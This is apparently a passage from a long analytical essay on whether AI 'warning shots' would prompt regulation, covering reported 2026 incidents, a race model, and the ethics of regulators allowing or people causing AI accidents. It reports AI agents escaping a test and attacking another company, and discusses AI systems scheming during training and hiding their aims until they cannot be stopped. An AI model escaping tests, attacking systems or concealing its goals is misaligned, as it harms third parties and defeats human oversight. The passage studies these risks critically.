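| People attribute it to AI | Yes, but many also blamed OpenAI's decisions |
| It produces a backlash against AI development | Partly: most people wanted to slow down, few to stop |
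| A suitable policy is ready | Partly: there were several bills but no agreement |

The incidents were weakest in their effect on ordinary life. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut down its pipeline. The attack did no physical damage, but people remembered it because they had to queue for petrol. Few people outside the software industry use Hugging Face, so most had no reason to notice that anything was wrong. One truck driver in the Los Angeles Times article had *The Terminator* in mind when he talked about AI, but he worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job.

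Attribution was much clearer than for Covid-19, because OpenAI itself said that its agents were responsible, but people could still argue about what had gone wrong. Cappelen and colleagues expected people who profit from AI to blame accidents on human error, but in 2026 it was often the industry's critics who did. Dozens of public interest groups wrote to Congress that the attack arose from OpenAI's choices about what to build and how to test it, and Branch called it a foreseeable failure of governance. They may well have been right. But if one company's poor decisions caused the attack, better decisions could prevent another, so their explanation supports strict rules for testing more directly than it supports a ban.

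The kind of harm involved also limited the backlash. An AI needs similar skills to break into a computer system and to find and repair the system's weaknesses, so a cyberattack also gives developers a reason to build better AI for defense. Anthropic made this argument in 2025, after hackers used its models for espionage. An accident that better AI could not help defend against would be harder to use as an argument for more development.

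Much of the SAFE AI Act could still take effect too late. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI began releasing a substantially more capable model only about six weeks after disclosing the attack.

### Would the most dangerous systems give a warning?

People were able to stop the AI systems involved in all the incidents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think this is to be expected. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, they argue that a superintelligent AI would do nothing alarming until it could win, so it would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to shut it down. They conclude that any disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system.

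In a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether a model that understood its situation might behave well during training so that its developers would not change its goals and would later trust it with more power. He put the chance at about 25 per cent, assuming developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme.

If warnings come only from weaker systems, people may draw the wrong lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could reply that the real danger was bad users, or that a more intelligent model would have seen through the terrorist and refused to help. Either way, the disaster would become a reason to build stronger AI. People might also get used to the warnings. Each escape attempt would be only a little more serious than the one before, so none would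 seem like news until one succeeded.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies can learn from small accidents as other engineers do. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to particular wires near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers cannot find the specific cause, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. If this is right, there is less reason to expect safety work on weak systems to prepare people for strong ones.

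A dangerous system might reveal itself early for two reasons. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model that expected its successor to have different goals would have little to gain by waiting. AI systems also have very uneven abilities, so one might be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at judging whether it would be caught.

The incidents of 2026 are not enough to settle which of these views is right. They show that some AI systems misbehave openly long before they are unstoppable, but Yudkowsky and Soares agree with that. If OpenAI's agents were only trying to understand a test, their behaviour is little evidence of how a system would act if it aimed to gain power and had a reason to hide it. A list of known incidents could not rule out such a system, because a system that hid successfully would not be on the list.

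The reaction to the incidents is more informative. In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that humanity had met earlier signs of danger with a collective shrug. The response a year later was much stronger, and some of it was aimed at far more powerful systems than the ones that had attacked Hugging Face. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence permanently, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government require meaningful human oversight of AI research that AI systems carry out. Yudkowsky and Soares had allowed for such a response, which they compare to the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used the largely unrelated attacks to do so. They expected a minor AI disaster to lead to action against superintelligence only if people were already worried about superintelligence, and the earlier polls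 suggest that many were.

Warnings may become rarer even if no AI tries to hide. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that it was getting harder to understand why the models did what they did. Developers who understand less of what a model is doing will catch fewer problems before they become serious. Companies can also suppress warnings, as the delay over the German website shows. A law requiring companies to report incidents would help with suppression, but not with the difficulty of understanding the models.

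### Would a warning slow the race?

Even a warning that everyone understood might not slow anyone down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two rivals, such as the United States and China, to deploy an AI that can outperform people at every mental task. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are:

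Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

V is the value of the AI if it is safe, and π is the probability that it is safe. S is the share of the value that goes to the follower, which Tan expects to be close to zero. D is the cost that each of them suffers if the AI causes a catastrophe, and I is what the leader spends to deploy it. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of going first:

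Leader − Follower = (1 − 2S) × π × V − I

The catastrophe would hurt both rivals equally whichever of them caused it, so neither can avoid it by holding back. Its size therefore doesn't affect the decision, which is why D has disappeared.

Suppose that V is 100, π is 0.8, D is 1,000, I is 10 and the follower gets nothing. The leader can expect 80 − 200 − 10, or −130, and the follower can expect −200. Both would prefer that nobody deployed the AI, which would give each zero. But a country that expects its rival to deploy would rather lose 130 than 200, so it tries to deploy first. Tan calls the range of cases in which rivals race despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". If an accident convinces both that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, the payoffs fall to −330 and −400, but the advantage of going first is still 70.

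A warning can even speed up the race. If each rival believes that its own AI would be safer than the other's, the advantage of going first, with nothing for the follower, becomes:

π(own) × V − I + D × (π(own) − π(rival))

D matters again, and a larger D now favours going first. If a country thinks its own AI has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.7, the advantage of going first is 170 when D is 1,000 and 270 when D is 2,000. The more the country fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to be the one in charge. This holds when π(own) is greater than π(rival). Both rivals can easily believe that their own AI is safer, though at most one of them can be right.

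The same formula also has a more hopeful implication, which Tan does not discuss. If an accident persuades a country that its own AI is less safe than its rival's, a larger D gives it a stronger reason to let the rival go first. An accident could also lower both estimates of π, which would reduce the value of winning. In the example, though, both countries would have to put the chance of safety below 10 per cent before going first lost its appeal.

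Tan therefore expects a warning shot to matter only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. One way is a penalty that only the leader pays. Developers would post money before deploying an AI and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the penalty would have to be twice D to make a private developer as cautious as someone who cared about both sides. He concedes that nobody could post enough to cover the destruction of civilisation, but thinks smaller sums would still help. The other way is to share the prize, since going first would bring no advantage if the follower received half of the value.

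The model depends on the assumption that if one rival waits, the other will go ahead. Tan mentions a 2025 RAND Corporation study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. With the numbers above, a country that breaks an agreement to wait gets −130 instead of zero, so neither has a reason to break it. If D were only 100, a country would gain 50 by breaking the agreement. An accident that raised both countries' estimates of D from 100 to 1,000 could therefore lead both to keep an agreement that neither would have kept before, as long as each could check what the other was doing.

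Tan replies that this applies before a race has begun, whereas his model describes a race in which each side already assumes the other will continue. But those assumptions can change, and inspections and treaties are meant to change them. Tan's result is convincing for a country or company acting alone, but it does not rule out that a warning would help rivals reach an agreement.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits the model. Trump cited China as a reason not to slow down, senators at Hawley's hearing disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead, and most Americans wanted to stay ahead even though they were worried. The White House accord was voluntary, so it did little to change anyone's payoffs.

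OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their work without any guarantee that their competitors would do the same, which seems to contradict the model. But an attack on another company is not a shared catastrophe. OpenAI faced the lawsuit, the investigation and the loss of trust while its competitors could carry on, so the accident imposed something like Tan's private penalty. This may also explain why the pauses were mostly short and covered only some of the companies' work. Amodei, Altman and Musk called for the whole industry to slow down, as one would expect from rivals who would each accept a pause if the others did too.

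The SAFE AI Act would change the payoffs more than anything else the incidents have prompted. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, much as Hawley suggested when he said a company should pay for what it breaks. It would also let the government impose limits on every American developer, so that a careful developer would not fall behind its American competitors. But it would not bind developers in China, and the American and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to talk.

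## A regulator who keeps safety rules weak and hopes for an accident

Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who fears the AI systems that companies are developing but knows that no party has the political strength to ban them. The regulator believes that an accident is the best hope of changing this, and so interprets the safety rules as requiring very little, which makes an accident more likely. An official who watched Congress debate AI bills through the autumn of 2026 without passing one might similarly conclude that only a worse accident would produce a ban, and could act the same way if they also interpreted the safety rules.

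Vredenburgh's argument has four steps:

1. Governments are unlikely to ban dangerous AI by reflecting on the risk, because whether precaution requires a ban depends on how many decisions they consider together. That leaves the hope of an accident.
2. A regulator who keeps the rules weak so that an accident will win support for a ban uses the victims as a mere means.
3. A regulator who keeps them weak to promote economic growth does not use the victims in this way, but has no particular reason to expect an accident bad enough to cause a ban and mild enough for humanity to survive.
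4. If the people in charge refuse to use anyone as a mere means, humanity's survival therefore depends largely on luck.

The bind she describes arises only for people who accept something like the doctrine of double effect, because the contrast between the two regulators assumes it.

### Approving one system at a time

The first step draws on *Time for Caution* (2020) by Johanna Thoma, also a philosopher at the London School of Economics at the time. Thoma observes that risks grave enough to call for precaution usually build up over time. A precautionary principle is therefore useful only if it governs a whole series of decisions, which the usual formulations do not make clear. She argues that even such a principle encourages people to delay, because its threshold is too vague for any one step to clearly cross it, and because people often ignore risks they have already survived.

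Suppose a government must not accept more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each AI system it approves has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one at the moment of release and none afterwards. A hundred approvals together carry a risk of about 9.5 per cent, so the government should reject a plan to approve a hundred. It could approve 51 and stay just under the limit. Once it has released those 51 safely, they pose no further danger, and the next 51 again carry a risk of less than 5 per cent. A government that considers only future risk can therefore keep approving systems indefinitely.

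Ignoring past risks can be reasonable. A driver who has come home safely from a thousand trips has no reason to add up the dangers of those trips when she decides whether to make another. The problem is difficult because reasoning that is sensible for each decision can defeat the purpose of the principle.

Cappelen and colleagues answer Vredenburgh on this first step only. They argue that an ideal decision-maker would ban AI once the accumulated risk crossed the limit. If that decision-maker disregards risks already survived, however, the limit is reached only if the risk ahead keeps growing, as it may well do with AI. Suppose the first system carries a one in a thousand risk of catastrophe and each new system is 10 per cent riskier than the last. A government judging each system by itself would approve 42 of them and refuse the next. The principle would eventually require a ban, but only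 after the government had run a total risk of catastrophe of more than 40 per cent.

Legislators can deal with this by setting the scope themselves. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires governments to limit total emissions for each five-year period, so that many small decisions have to fit within one total. The Act is a modest counterexample to Vredenburgh's pessimism about politicians. Governments can measure emissions, but nobody knows how to measure the extinction risk that one more AI system adds. The SAFE AI Act's proposed limits on how fast capabilities may grow would be a rough substitute, since capabilities are easier to test than danger.

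*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law could in theory require precautionary regulation of AI even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. Opponents of regulation treat that disagreement as a reason to wait.

A stricter principle might be too strict for any government to accept. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that two plausible versions are hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Under such a version, a government might have to give up every medicine that AI could help discover in exchange for a tiny reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Few governments would do that, so Vredenburgh is probably right to predict that reflection will not produce a ban. But the prediction is about politicians, and a good law could make it false.

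### Two regulators and two hospitals

Two hypothetical regulators, Adams and Grant, sign identical rules and foresee the same number of deaths, but Adams wants an accident and Grant wants growth. Vredenburgh thinks that only Adams uses the victims.

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) discusses a pair of cases much like this one, in which doctors lack the resources to treat everyone with a dangerous new disease. In the first case, they treat the patients who are easiest to cure, and the others die. In the second, they deliberately leave some patients untreated to learn how the disease develops, which will help them save more people later. The doctors' choice seems harder to justify in the second case, even if it does as much good as in the first.

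Adams is like the doctors who study their untreated patients, except that he hopes to gain political support instead of medical knowledge. Grant is more like the doctors who treat the easiest cases, provided that growth brings comparable benefits. Neither group of doctors gives anyone the disease. So even if withholding a safeguard only allows harm, Adams may still be using people.

Quinn's explanation is that the doctors running the study presume that their patients are available for the doctors' purposes. Adams presumes the same about the public.

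### Deaths or alarm

Adams might protest that he never wanted anyone to die. He wanted people to be alarmed, and the deaths were a terrible consequence of the only way he knew to alarm them.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised this difficulty about the terror bomber. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, explain Bennett's point that the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. If they then came back to life, her plan would still have worked. Adams could say the same. If the victims of an AI accident turned out to be alive the day after Congress passed a ban, he would be delighted, and the ban would still be law.

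Most people find this defence absurd, but it is hard to say why. Philippa Foot imagined explorers trapped in a cave by a fat man stuck in its mouth, with floodwater rising behind them and a stick of dynamite to hand. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to claim that they intended only to blow him out of the way, not to kill him. The natural reply is that his death is too close to what they intend for them to separate the two. Philosophers call the task of saying how close is close enough the "problem of closeness", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged.

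The doctrine of double effect needs a limit on how narrowly agents can describe what they intend. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that if agents intend only what is strictly necessary for their plans, the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive". Almost anyone who kills could describe what they intended so narrowly that it left out the death. Feeling guilty would not make Adams's conduct permissible. *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, a paper on intention and evaluation, notes that a terror bomber may regret the killings and still act impermissibly.

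Adams has a more plausible defence than Bennett's bomber if he hopes for a near-accident. He might want an AI system to cause a scare like the American laboratory incidents of 2014, perhaps by nearly shutting down a power grid. He knows that people may die instead because of the weak rules, but their deaths really would not be part of his plan.

Our disapproval of Adams may also mislead us about what he intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a track worker to save a rare wildflower, people may be tempted to say that he meant to kill the worker. They may not say so of someone who diverts it to save five people, though the worker's death doesn't help the rescue in either case. If we call the deaths under Adams intended because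 we already think him wicked, it would be circular to use that intention as proof of his wickedness.

### Using people without wanting them dead

Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking instead whether an agent deliberately involves people in something to achieve a purpose through their involvement, and whether that involvement harms them. He calls this direct agency, even if the harm itself is of no use to the agent. He thinks it is harder to justify than indirect agency, in which the victims' involvement serves no such purpose or does not contribute to the harm.

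This counts against Adams even if he hopes for a near-accident. He leaves people exposed to dangerous systems because their exposure will frighten everyone else. A rogue AI that wrecked equipment on an uninhabited island would be much less useful to him.

Quinn also distinguishes between exploiting people and removing them as obstacles, and considers exploitation more objectionable. The explorers in the cave would have been no worse off if the fat man had stayed at home, whereas the terror bomber needs civilians to be there. Adams exploits people, since without anyone in danger he would have no accident to show Congress.

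The distinction explains much of what seems wrong with Adams, but it doesn't settle whether his plan is permissible. Quinn requires a greater benefit to justify direct agency but doesn't forbid it absolutely, and the benefit here might be the survival of humanity.

Fischer and colleagues doubt that Quinn has found the right distinction. They imagine a terror bomber who aims at a school, misses, and hits a hospital. What she intended for her victims never happened, so on Quinn's definition her agency is indirect. Yet she seems morally no better than a bomber who hits the school. The same problem could arise with Adams. Suppose he relaxes the rules for financial software, hoping for a market crash, but a company uses the same exemption to sell a faulty hospital system that kills patients. If the deaths lead to a ban, Quinn's definition seems to make him an indirect agent like Grant.

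Quinn could reply that Adams intended to expose the public in general to unsafe AI, and that the patients were part of the public. This natural reply requires a rule about how generally one may describe an intention. Fischer and colleagues object that Quinn's theory was supposed to make such rules unnecessary.

Another of their examples is more troubling for Grant. A bomb is about to explode beside valuable books in a library. In one version, we send Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry it away. In another, we carry it across the room ourselves and leave it on the table where she is working. She dies in both versions, and the books survive. Under Quinn's test, only the first counts as direct agency, because Mary's presence is of no use to us in the second. But leaving a bomb beside her seems just as hard to justify as sending her to carry it away.

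So even if Grant's plan doesn't use the victims, weak rules are justified only if the growth is worth the deaths and she keeps those deaths as few as she reasonably can. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Michael Walzer with showing that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it. If a cheap shutdown device would prevent many deaths and barely slow the economy, Grant has to require it.

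This weakens Vredenburgh's comparison, in which both regulators have equally loose rules. If Grant takes the doctrine of double effect seriously, her rules will be stricter than those Adams wants, and there will be fewer accidents for anyone to use.

### Acting because an accident will happen

Frances Kamm proposes a distinction that might help Grant more. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), she describes a host who wants to throw a party but would not do it if she had to clean up alone. The host realises that her guests will feel indebted to her and help. She throws the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted. Her aim is to have fun, and their indebtedness removes a reason against throwing the party.

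Another of Kamm's examples is closer to the AI case. A country wants to bomb a munitions factory, but the attack will be pointless if the enemy rebuilds the factory at once. The bombs will also kill children nearby, and their parents will be too grief-stricken to rebuild it. The country attacks only because the deaths will prevent rebuilding, but Kamm holds that it need not be killing the children in order to cause grief.

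Suppose Grant wants weak rules for the sake of growth but worries that they will eventually lead to an AI that destroys humanity. This worry would normally stop her. But she realises that weak rules will also lead to smaller accidents, which will probably frighten governments into a ban before that happens, so she keeps the rules weak. On Kamm's view, she acts because there will be accidents, but not in order to bring them about.

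The difference would show if accidents turned out to be rarer than expected. Adams would have a reason to weaken the rules further, while Grant would have a reason to tighten them, because she could no longer count on a ban to prevent the catastrophe.

If Kamm is right, a regulator can rely on accidents without aiming at them. This doesn't help defend Adams, whose only purpose is to bring about an accident. It helps defend Grant only if growth is worth the expected deaths and she has good evidence that a limited accident will come before an existential one. Humanity's survival would depend on that order, and an AI that hid its aims until it was too strong to stop could reverse it. One may also doubt the distinction between relying on accidents and aiming at them, because if Grant would refuse to sign unless she expected people to die, their deaths seem to be part of her reason for supporting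 the policy.

### Whether intentions matter

All of this assumes that a regulator's intentions can affect what the regulator is permitted to do. Judith Jarvis Thomson denied this. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she imagines a pilot who has orders to bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks whether he may drop the bombs. She thought it would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on which of the two he would intend to destroy. He needs to know how important the factory is and how many children will die, which he can't learn by examining his intentions.

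A regulator such as Adams could ask for the same kind of advice, and nobody would tell him that weak safety rules are acceptable as long as he thinks about economic growth while he signs them.

T. M. Scanlon reached a similar conclusion in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argued that intentions usually matter to how we should judge a person, but not to whether the act is permissible. He still held that terror bombing is wrong, whatever the bomber intends, because the military value of destroying a legitimate target can sometimes justify civilian deaths, but the value of frightening the survivors cannot.

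This removes the moral difference between Adams's signing and Grant's, but it does not justify Adams's plan. Suppose weak rules would save 300 lives through faster medical research but cause accidents that kill 200 people. If that is enough to justify the rules, both regulators may sign, although Adams's reasons reflect badly on him. Now suppose the rules would save only 100 lives and the accidents would still kill 200. Only the political usefulness of the deaths could make up the difference. If Scanlon's point about terror bombing applies here too, a regulator may not count that benefit, so neither of them may sign.

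A defender of double effect can reply that intentions sometimes clearly affect whether an act is permissible. An employer who rejects an applicant for lack of experience may be acting permissibly, but one who rejects the same applicant out of racial prejudice is not. Scanlon accepted that there are such exceptions and that intentions help predict what people will do. If a faulty system kills ten people, Grant will want the company to fix it, while Adams will be tempted to wait for a bigger accident. Their rules may be identical at first, but they are unlikely to stay that way.

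Vredenburgh's second step is therefore sounder than the doctrine she bases it on. Adams may not justify weak rules by appealing to the alarm that harm to their victims will cause, whether the fault lies in his intention or in the benefit he counts.

### Whether the victims could agree

Vredenburgh says that Adams makes the victims suffer for the benefit of others. Adams could answer that, before the accident, the victims stood to benefit too. Suppose an accident would kill 30,000 people in a country of 300 million. If everyone were equally exposed, each person would face a risk of one in 10,000. If the resulting ban reduced each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in 1,000, it would lower their risk by ten times as much as the accident raised it, so everyone would have a selfish reason to accept the accident and the ban together.

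But people can have a reason to agree without agreeing, and Adams has not asked them. The risks would also be unequal, since patients in a hospital run by AI would face more danger than a farmer with an old tractor.

If Adams did ask, he would probably find that he did not need an accident. People who knowingly accepted a risk of death to get AI banned would already believe it was dangerous enough to ban, so he could ask them to support a ban directly. An accident might still be useful if a country's own people were convinced but its rivals were not, though it would then have to persuade foreign governments whose own citizens had not been killed.

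### How much depends on luck

Vredenburgh's third step suggests that Grant's policy is less promising than Adams's because Grant is not trying to produce an accident of the right size. But if their rules are the same, the accidents will be the same too, at least at first. Adams can improve his chances only by choosing which safeguards to omit and by leaving known faults unfixed.

Adams would still have little control over the result. OpenAI designed and ran the test its agents escaped from in July 2026, yet it did not expect them to attack another company. A regulator would know even less than OpenAI did about what a system was likely to do. Adams might want a disaster that killed ten thousand people and get one that killed nobody or everybody. His plan depends on luck nearly as much as Grant's does, so a regulator who rejects it on moral grounds gives up less than the bind suggests.

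A regulator who refuses to aim for accidents can still prepare to use them. Price, a third regulator, makes the rules as strict as he can justify. He also requires companies to keep records that would show what caused an accident, drafts an emergency ban, and tries to agree with other governments on what would trigger the ban. Cappelen and colleagues call this accident leveraging.

Good preparation can offset the effect of strict rules on the chance of a ban. Suppose again that an accident with ten thousand deaths has a 0.20 chance of happening and, if it happens, a 0.20 chance of leading to a ban. If Price's rules halve the first chance and his preparations double the second, the chance of an accident that leads to a ban stays at 0.04, but the expected number of deaths falls from 2,000 to 1,000. Preparation may not be able to double the chance that an accident leads to a ban, but Price can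 at least work on it without hurting anyone.

Someone can prepare for deaths in this way without wanting them. A transplant coordinator knows that some organs will come from people who die on the roads, and she keeps a surgical team ready. This is not wrong, but it would be wrong for her to lobby against crash barriers.

Price's two tasks could still conflict, because he can't use an accident that he has prevented. Governments can reduce the temptation to allow accidents by giving the tasks to different people. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft safety, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes. Congress made the board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. A similar body for AI could press for a ban after an accident without having had any say over the rules beforehand.

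### Duties of office

The discussion so far would also apply to private citizens with unusual influence, but holding office as a regulator makes Adams's conduct harder to defend. A passer-by who lets a stranger drown may have been unkind or worse, but a lifeguard who does it so that the council will buy a better rescue boat has betrayed the person he was there to protect. People swim further out when a lifeguard is on duty, and they may trust an AI system with their savings or medical care because they assume a regulator has checked it. Adams benefits from this trust because it exposes more people to harm.

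In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues don't address Vredenburgh's charge that the regulator, Adams, uses people as mere means. But the criterion they gave in reply to Sterri and Skjelbred for allowing an accident in the morally relevant sense fits Adams well, because people ordinarily expect a safety regulator to protect them, and once he learns of a particular fault, he knows he could prevent an accident. If the early accidents were too small, Adams would have to leave such faults alone.

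Adams could argue that he has a duty to protect everyone, including the billions who would die in an existential catastrophe. He has some freedom to choose whom to protect. If he has only enough inspectors for power stations or shops, he may send them to the power stations, even if someone dies in a shop as a result. This is like treating the patients who are easiest to cure. But leaving the shops uninspected because a death there would be good publicity is more like leaving patients untreated in order to study them.

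The law also restricts what purposes officials may use their powers for, even if Thomson is right that intentions don't affect the morality of private acts. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), Britain's highest court held that a minister must use his discretion to promote the policy and objects of the Act that gave it to him. A legislature that passes an AI safety law gives the regulator power to prevent accidents, so he can't lawfully use that power to let them happen in order to change the legislature's mind about a ban.

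Adams would therefore have to give a false reason for his rules, probably economic growth. In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked a plan to ask about citizenship in the census because the government's stated reason appeared contrived. A court that discovered what Adams was doing could reject his rules on similar grounds.

Kant proposed a more general test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), under which an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its principle is incompatible with being made public. Some secrecy passes this test. A food inspector can keep the dates of her visits secret while telling everyone that she makes surprise visits. Adams's plan fails, because if he announced that he was leaving out safeguards in the hope that an accident would frighten people, they would demand the safeguards and probably his resignation.

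Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought it could sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Adams might agree, but he would have to be sure of keeping the secret. If people learned that Adams had wanted the accident, they would blame him instead of AI, and AI companies could say the technology needed only an honest regulator. Later warnings about AI would also be easier to dismiss as another trick.

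Price can publish his whole policy, which is to try to prevent accidents and, if a serious one happens anyway, to recommend the ban he has already drafted.

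## Causing an AI accident on purpose

A regulator who weakens the rules leaves an accident to chance, but a few writers have asked whether somebody should cause one deliberately. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described the underlying idea that a small or medium-sized catastrophe might work like an inoculation, by exposing civilisation to a threat it can survive and prompting precautions against one it can't. Bostrom called this a rather callous reason to welcome disasters, and he was not discussing whether to cause them.

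### Two forum posts and their readers

*The Case for Inspiring Disasters*, which the pseudonymous stecas posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2020, argues that some disasters may not be worth preventing, because the response to them could prevent worse ones. Its examples include Covid-19 and the founding of the United Nations after the Second World War. The author denied suggesting that anyone should cause a disaster, and changed the title after readers pointed out that it could sound like a call to action. The post singles out AI as a risk that humanity would probably not survive, but it lists safety failures in self-driving cars among the problems that people might do better to leave alone. The author had been discussing with a friend how such failures could make AI safety work more credible.

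The post supports its argument with a simulation. Endurable and terminal disasters arrive at random, each at its own average rate, and a terminal one ends humanity. Whenever an endurable disaster is severe enough to alarm people, both rates fall slightly towards a lower limit. Simulated civilisations that started with a higher rate of endurable disasters lasted much longer on average.

With the numbers stecas chose, about 37 per cent of endurable disasters are severe enough to cause alarm, and each of those removes 1 per cent of the gap between the current rates and the limit. Halving the gap would therefore take 69 alarming disasters, or roughly 190 endurable ones, so the model gives little reason to cause one. The model also leaves out any way for a disaster to make extinction more likely, so its favourable result is unsurprising. When a reader objected that a catastrophe could leave humanity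 weaker, stecas agreed that large disasters can lead to others, as the First World War helped to cause the Second.

Other readers objected on moral grounds. One thought the post uncooperative with the rest of humanity, and another said that most people's ordinary morality would condemn it. stecas answered with a version of the trolley problem in which pulling the lever would divert the trolley from one group of people towards another that is probably larger. stecas argued that even a follower of Kant should leave the lever alone. That seems right, but it defends only a decision not to intervene. The story of the doomed climber, from Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, has the same limit, because refusing to hand her chalk is different from pulling her off the wall at four feet.

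*Vaccination against ASI*, a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI) on the forum LessWrong, proposes causing a catastrophe deliberately. The author argues that people usually learn from their mistakes, but the first AI catastrophe would probably kill everyone, so humanity should arrange a smaller one to learn from. The author expects destruction comparable to that of the Second World War, and thinks it would be worthwhile if extinction were otherwise almost certain.

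That war killed at least 70 million people, so the proposed event would be far too destructive to count as what Cappelen and colleagues call a non-catastrophic accident. The plan's author also thinks people can't keep AI from killing everyone, but the plan requires them to choose an AI strong enough to terrify the world and weak enough to be defeated. One reader called it the most "super-villain plan" they had seen on the site, though they saw some merit in simulating such an event if nothing could escape from the simulation. Another said that villains in fiction invent external enemies to unite people. The author admitted that the idea raised difficult ethical questions and said they would love someone to prove it wrong.

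### Inoculating people against the warning

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is very pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, but he has nonetheless written a paper against causing AI failures on purpose. One of his arguments uses the comparison with vaccines against the idea. In psychology, inoculation means exposing people to a weak dose of a message, which can make them resist a stronger one.

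*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the theory to William McGuire, who proposed in 1961 that weakened counterarguments build up mental defences much as weakened germs lead the body to produce antibodies. In McGuire's early experiments, people read weak attacks on beliefs they had taken for granted, such as the value of brushing their teeth, and rebuttals to them. When they later met a stronger attack, they held on to the belief better than people who had read only arguments in its favour. Banas and Rains's 2010 review of many such studies confirmed the effect and found that the resistance extended to arguments the treatment had not covered.

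Suppose most people believe AI is safe enough. A minor accident is a weak argument against that belief, and the company responsible soon answers it, for example by saying it has found and fixed the fault. When somebody later presents better evidence of danger, people already know how to dismiss it. Because resistance to one argument can spread to others, an accident with a delivery robot might even make people less receptive to warnings about superintelligence.

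Something like this may already have happened among specialists. In *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that early signs of trouble appeared in systems too weak to threaten anyone, which left researchers "inoculated against concern". *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* describes a similar pattern in industry. After a steel plant explodes, investigators find many earlier faults. None had led to disaster, and the people in charge, who had reasons to carry on, had concluded that the danger was exaggerated.

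The analogy has limits, because people can't refute a death toll the way they can refute an essay. Even the incidents of 2026, which killed no one, led legislators to propose bills. Still, Yampolskiy's argument creates a problem for anyone choosing the size of an accident. A small one may make people more resistant to later warnings, while a large one is harder to dismiss because it kills more people.

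### When the lives saved equal the lives lost

Suppose that an accident would kill 10,000 people and that extinction would kill eight billion. If the accident can only help, it breaks even when it lowers the chance of extinction by

10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000125

or 1.25 in a million. This is a tiny amount. By the estimates of the cultural plateau fan, who thinks a ban is humanity's best hope, an accident would achieve it by making a ban less than two in a million likelier.

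But an accident could also make extinction more likely. Let *b* be the amount by which it lowers the chance of extinction in the ways that help, and *h* the amount by which it raises that chance in the ways that backfire. The expected number of lives saved is then

8,000,000,000 × (b − h) − 10,000

The table gives some invented examples.

| Benefit (b) | Backfire (h) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
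| 1.25 in a million | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 in a million | 1.25 in a million | −10,000 |
| 1 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 7,990,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1.1 per cent | −8,010,000 |

In the last two rows, a difference of 0.2 percentage points changes the result from about eight million lives saved to about eight million lost. Nobody can estimate these numbers that precisely. Even the sample estimates of P(doom) from Cappelen and colleagues differ enormously, and P(doom) is easier to think about than the effect of one crime on it.

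Even if *h* seems far-fetched to some people, those who worry about AI can't ignore a small chance that their own remedy would cause extinction. They answer claims that extinction is improbable with the principle that the greater the possible damage, the less likely a risk has to be before people take it seriously. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes its title as a slogan for this principle.

Loss of control is the most obvious way for the act to backfire. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Deliberately causing an accident defeats the first layer. If response then had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and resilience a one in 100 chance of failing after that,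 the risk of extinction would be one in 100,000, which is eight times the break-even figure.

The response could also do harm. The Second World War led to the United Nations, but it also led the United States to build nuclear weapons. Governments fighting a rogue AI might similarly spend heavily on a stronger one to defeat it.

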